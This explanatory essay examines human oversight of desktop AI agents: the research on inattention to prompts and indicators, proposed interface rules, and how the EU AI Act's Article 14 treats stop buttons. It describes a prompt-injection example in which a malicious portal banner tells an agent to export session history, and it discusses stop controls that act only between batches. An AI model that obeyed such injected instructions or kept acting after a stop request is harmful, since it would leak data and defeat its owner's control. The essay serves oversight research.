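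A developer supervising a coding agent can rerun the tests after every change and restore yesterday's code if they fail. This is harder with an agent that controls a desktop, because no equivalent test checks whether an email went to the right client, and a sent email can't be undone.

### Lights, signs and long watches

Some of these weaknesses have little to do with AI. In 2015, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people notice the small light that shows a laptop's camera is recording. They found that 45% of people working at the computer noticed it, compared with 5% of people doing a paper task in front of it. A larger indicator on the screen raised those figures to 93% and 59%.

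These results are fairly encouraging for agent cursors and notifications, since most people looking at the screen notice a big enough sign. But four in ten of the people focused on their papers missed even the better indicator, and Claude's notification disappears after a few seconds.

People are worse at noticing that a sign is missing. In 2007, Stuart Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to log in to online banking and removed the browser's signs of a secure connection. Nobody withheld a password because the signs were missing. An owner who relies on an agent's cursor to know when the agent is active faces the same problem when the cursor fails to appear.

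Repeated prompts reduce attention further. Salerno and colleagues compare the habit of clicking through permission prompts to earlier findings that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them.

People lose concentration even when they have nothing else to do. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Watching an agent work through 300 newsletters is a similar task, with long stretches of correct clicks and perhaps one click that matters. The task gets duller as agents improve and make fewer errors.

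### Can better oversight do better?

A defender of human oversight could fairly object that most of these people had poor tools: long logs, a prompt for every trivial step, and decisions that came up only when the agent was already waiting. There is some evidence that better summaries, fewer and better placed prompts, and plans agreed beforehand could each produce different results.

In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, summaries saved time but did not help people catch more errors. The most promising part of the display was its list of assumptions. Participants praised it, and two in the second study used it to find mistakes. For the invoice, such a line might read "Two contacts are called Miller; I chose the one you wrote to last week." This gives the owner a fact she needs and wouldn't find in a list of clicks. However, the agent can list only the assumptions it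 identifies, and an agent that picks the wrong Miller may not have detected that there were two.

In Anthropic's experiment, 17% of testers rejected a dangerous command early in a session, and that share fell to 5% over a long session. This decline is the main argument for fewer prompts. Asking less often should keep the rate closer to 17%, but even at that rate about five in six testers approve the command.

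Yan's experiment is more discouraging. The automated review removed eight harmless prompts and kept the prompts for every unrequested action, which is close to the best a filter can do. People still approved 46% of those actions, compared with 40% when they had to answer all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case filtering would help only over a longer day.

When a prompt appears during a task may matter more than how many prompts there are. In the dark-pattern study, people almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them something, for example before placing an order. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps partway through a task instead of only at the end, when an early error may already have spoiled the later steps. This preference supports stopping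 a batch at the draft email, but it doesn't establish that people catch more mistakes there.

People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is short, comes before any work is done, and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the effect of a particular command. Users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, so the 39% isn't a measure of how often they averted danger.

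In the aquarium task, participants could read and edit the agent's plan before it started, yet ten of the twelve results were wrong. The correct answer depended on questions that arose only when the agent reached the ticket page, such as whether the family lived in Washington State and which day's price to use. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

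Decisions made in advance protected people best when they were firm and the software enforced them. Yan's participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules, but those rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice, read or resist anything. Most people understandably avoided "never" because the day's legitimate tasks also included spending, sending and deleting, and a flat ban would have blocked those too. A rule that applies to a single task avoids some of that conflict. For example, an owner who wants one invoice forwarded can forbid all deletion until it is done without blocking anything the task requires.

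## Legal and proposed requirements for visibility and interruption

Developers mostly decide whether to give users a visible cursor, a confirmation prompt or a stop key, and they can remove any of these in an update. Some researchers want regulators to make such features compulsory. The EU's AI Act will require a way to stop certain AI systems from December 2027, but many desktop agents may never fall under this rule.

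### Regulating the interface

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 systems, including Operator, Claude Code and Magentic-UI. They collected screenshots of the controls, grouped those with similar functions, and arrived at six design patterns that a regulator could require:

| Pattern | What the owner gets | Difficulty |
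| :- | :- | :- |
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A record of each step, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not match what produced the action |
| Control transfer | A way to interrupt the agent or take over | Some actions are already in progress or have just finished |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, the agent needs her supervision and collects less information | She may be present without paying attention |
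| Custom rules | Her own conditions for approval, which override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions | Rules can be ambiguous or malicious |
| Editable memory | She can read, correct and delete what the agent has stored about her | Developers may bury the option in a settings menu |
| Sandbox status | A display showing that the agent works in an isolated environment, and whether the isolation still holds | A poor measure could show a broken sandbox as healthy |

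Feng and colleagues classify only two of the 22 systems as computer-use systems, and the others include coding assistants, browser agents and research tools. They didn't test whether any pattern prevents mistakes, so their list is better evidence of what developers can build than of what protects an owner.

Control transfer covers interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, in which she also assumes direct control of the environment or of a step in the task. If the agent has addressed an invoice to the wrong Miller, she can interrupt it, which leaves the draft as it is, or take over and correct the recipient herself. In Orca, a research browser, the user takes control by hovering over the agent's cursor, which isn't possible with Cua's cursor.

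Operator works in a separate browser, so its software has to hand control to the user. When an agent runs on the user's own desktop, the user already has the mouse and keyboard, so taking over has to include stopping the agent from using them. Otherwise, the agent's next keystrokes may land in text the user is correcting, such as an address.

Feng and colleagues point out that a stop control's usefulness depends on how it handles actions that are under way or have just finished. They leave open whether the agent should abort immediately, finish the current step or undo recent ones. Aborting may leave a step half-done, finishing a long step may add to the damage, and a sent message cannot be undone.

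A law that only required a stop button would leave this choice to the developer. If the law allowed the agent to finish its current step, it would also have to define a step, because a developer could otherwise count a whole batch or script as one step.

### Five forms of oversight while the agent works

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from security failures instead of interface designs. Its framework covers an agent's training, deployment, use and maintenance, and distinguishes the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where someone made it possible.

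Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner on the portal contains an instruction to export the whole session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files to cloud storage, and the software doesn't require approval before the upload. An owner watching the screen might stop the upload in time, but a narrower permission would block it without her intervention. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best control is usually the earliest one that still acts on the cause of the failure.

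For the period when the agent is working, they name five forms of oversight. They don't set pass marks, but a regulator could turn part of each into a test:

| Form of oversight | What a regulator could test | What remains a general aim |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Plan preview | Whether the plan appears before the first consequential action | A plan that covers everything important |
| Step confirmation | Whether the agent waits before every action on a fixed list | Recognising any step that is ambiguous or outside the usual scope |
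| Interruption, pause or takeover | How many actions start after a stop request | Giving people enough time to correct the agent |
| Explanation of actions | Whether an explanation accompanies each action | An explanation that is true and useful |
| Preference for reversible actions | Whether the agent uses the trash when it could also delete permanently | Choosing drafts and trial runs whenever the task allows |

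Chen and colleagues also want oversight to increase with the impact of an action. Ordinary navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. They say developers should explicitly define the oversight for money transfers, deletion, credentials, permission changes and external messages. A regulator could test this once it had settled the list of actions, and OpenAI's guidance on what to confirm would be a reasonable start.

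Both proposals cover plans, interruption and takeover. Feng and colleagues add memory and sandbox status, while Chen and colleagues add a preference for reversible actions. That preference partly addresses the problem of late stops, because stopping an agent one action too late usually causes less damage if it saves drafts and moves files to the trash.

Chen and colleagues divide responsibility for these controls among model developers, the teams that deploy an agent, its users, and the operators of its extension marketplaces. A law would have to be more specific, because an owner can't add a stop check to a harness she didn't write. Chen and colleagues call their work diagnostic and don't offer a safety proof, so an agent with all five forms of oversight could still be unsafe.

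### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the law's wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

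The people who supervise the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

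Article 14 does not require an agent cursor. A provider could offer a live view for monitoring, but might argue that an activity log is enough. The article also requires providers to help supervisors remain aware of automation bias, but sets no minimum for how many errors supervisors must catch. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, which would be a weak remedy for the inattention that experimenters have measured.

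The list also doesn't include approval before each action. Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

The power to "reverse" an output is less useful for an agent than for a system that makes recommendations. A manager can reject a bad recommendation, but an agent's output may be a click that has already sent an email.

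### When a desktop agent counts as high-risk

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 now applies from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as employment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

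The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Even after the new dates, the rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Desktop agents change so often that the exemption for existing systems may not last long for any of them, but regulators would have to decide which updates are significant. Replacing single clicks with whole scripts would probably count, since it changes what an overseer can interrupt.

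The European Commission says in its FAQ that the AI Act has no separate category for agents. An agent falls under the high-risk rules only if it meets the same test as any other AI system, which depends mainly on its intended purpose. An agent sold only to forward invoices and tidy an inbox would normally fall outside those rules. It probably wouldn't count as a safety component of a product, because the European Union excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. An agent sold to rate job applicants would normally be high-risk, unless one of the Act's exceptions applied.

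Most of the agents described so far can do both jobs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. This would apply especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them.

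That reading could bring many general desktop agents under Article 14. For example, Anthropic advises against using Claude in banking, healthcare and government apps, but this doesn't rule out rating job applicants in an ordinary mail program, so the advice might not keep the product out of the high-risk class.

But the guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts even when final. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. A narrower final version could leave most general desktop agents outside Article 14.

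Under the AI Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. A small company owner who repurposes an invoicing agent to screen applicants might therefore become responsible for a stop control she cannot repair. Adding a confirmation prompt wouldn't prevent this because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect under the draft guidelines on whether a system is high-risk.

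Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a stop button for agents that aren't high-risk. These agents may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules, for instance by telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. That notice could inform a client who receives an agent's message, but it doesn't help the owner stop the agent from sending it.

### Would a stop between model calls comply?

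Sending an invoice probably isn't a high-risk use, so suppose instead that a company uses a high-risk agent to rate job applicants and send rejections. Two applicants are named Miller, and the agent writes to the wrong one. As in the invoice example, it does this in a batch of six actions that ends with "Send".

The recruiter sees the wrong address after the third action and presses the stop button. The harness checks for a stop only between model calls, so it runs the remaining three actions and sends the rejection before it halts.

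Article 14 requires a way to interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state, but it sets no time limit, doesn't define "safe state" and doesn't mention batches. Whether the stop button complies is therefore a matter of interpretation.

The provider could argue that the agent does halt, after one batch at most, and never leaves a message half-written. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" give this argument some support, especially if most batches contain only harmless clicks.

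The case against the provider seems stronger here because Article 14 requires effective oversight during use and aims to prevent or minimise risks, and this button can't stop the remaining actions in the batch. Checking for a stop request before each action would be an easy improvement. In a fast batch, the provider would also need to end the batch before "Send" or require confirmation there. If every batch ended before a consequential action, a stop between model calls could be enough.

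The same reasoning applies even more strongly to scripts. If one model response contained a loop that rejected 300 applicants, a stop button that worked only after the loop finished would hardly count as a means of interruption.

However, stopping an agent immediately isn't always safe. Suppose the agent makes a folder of applications public so that an outside interviewer can download one, and its next action is to restrict access again. Stopping between the two would leave the applicants' data exposed. The agent would have to restore the restriction before halting, or at least tell the recruiter that the folder was still public. A provider has to plan for such cases before anyone presses the stop button.

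The European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and could use them to clarify whether a stop request must take effect before the next action.

### Should the law prescribe the design?

Many safeguards make an agent easier to use, so developers have a reason to offer them. Feng and colleagues still favour regulation because developers might remove a safeguard for convenience, under market pressure or after testing different versions of the product on users.

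They compare a legally required stop control to the unsubscribe button that several countries require in marketing emails. The recipient doesn't need to know how the company manages its mailing list, because the company has to build whatever makes the button work. Similarly, an owner can't inspect a harness, but a legal duty to provide a working stop control would make the developer add the checks it depends on.

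A common design for stop controls would also be easier to remember in an emergency. At present, a user might have to press Esc for Claude, enter a terminal command for Cua's driver or push the pointer into a corner for PyAutoGUI. Someone who uses several agents could easily try the wrong method while an agent is deleting her email.

The main argument against fixing a design in law is that agents change faster than laws. In the preview version of OpenAI's computer tool, each call contained one action, so a rule requiring a stop check between model calls would have covered every click. Now the same rule would let a whole batch of actions or a script run between checks. A mandatory agent cursor would not help either when a script runs in a browser without a visible window.

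Required features can also backfire. If a rule made owners approve every click, they would probably start approving without reading. Feng and colleagues recommend learning from the EU's attempts to regulate manipulative consent designs under its data protection law, and testing the effects on users. Their own proposal could backfire too, because an owner might supervise an agent less closely if a display shows that the sandbox is healthy.

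A law could require a result instead of a particular stop button. For example, it could require that an agent start no further actions after a stop request, except those needed to reach a safe state. To test this, an evaluator could start a batch of six actions, request a stop after the third and count the actions that follow, then repeat the test with a script, a long wait and an agent working in the background. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators verify interface rules. The EU's AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises and appoint outside experts, so it could commission tests like this one.

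Such a rule also has a drawback, since a small developer may find it easier to copy a prescribed button than to prove that every kind of action stops correctly. Regulators also can't test everything at once. Feng and colleagues advise starting with the features that developers have the least reason to provide voluntarily, such as sandbox status. A stop check inside batches is another good candidate, because buyers notice how fast an agent works but may not learn when it checks for a stop until they need to stop it.
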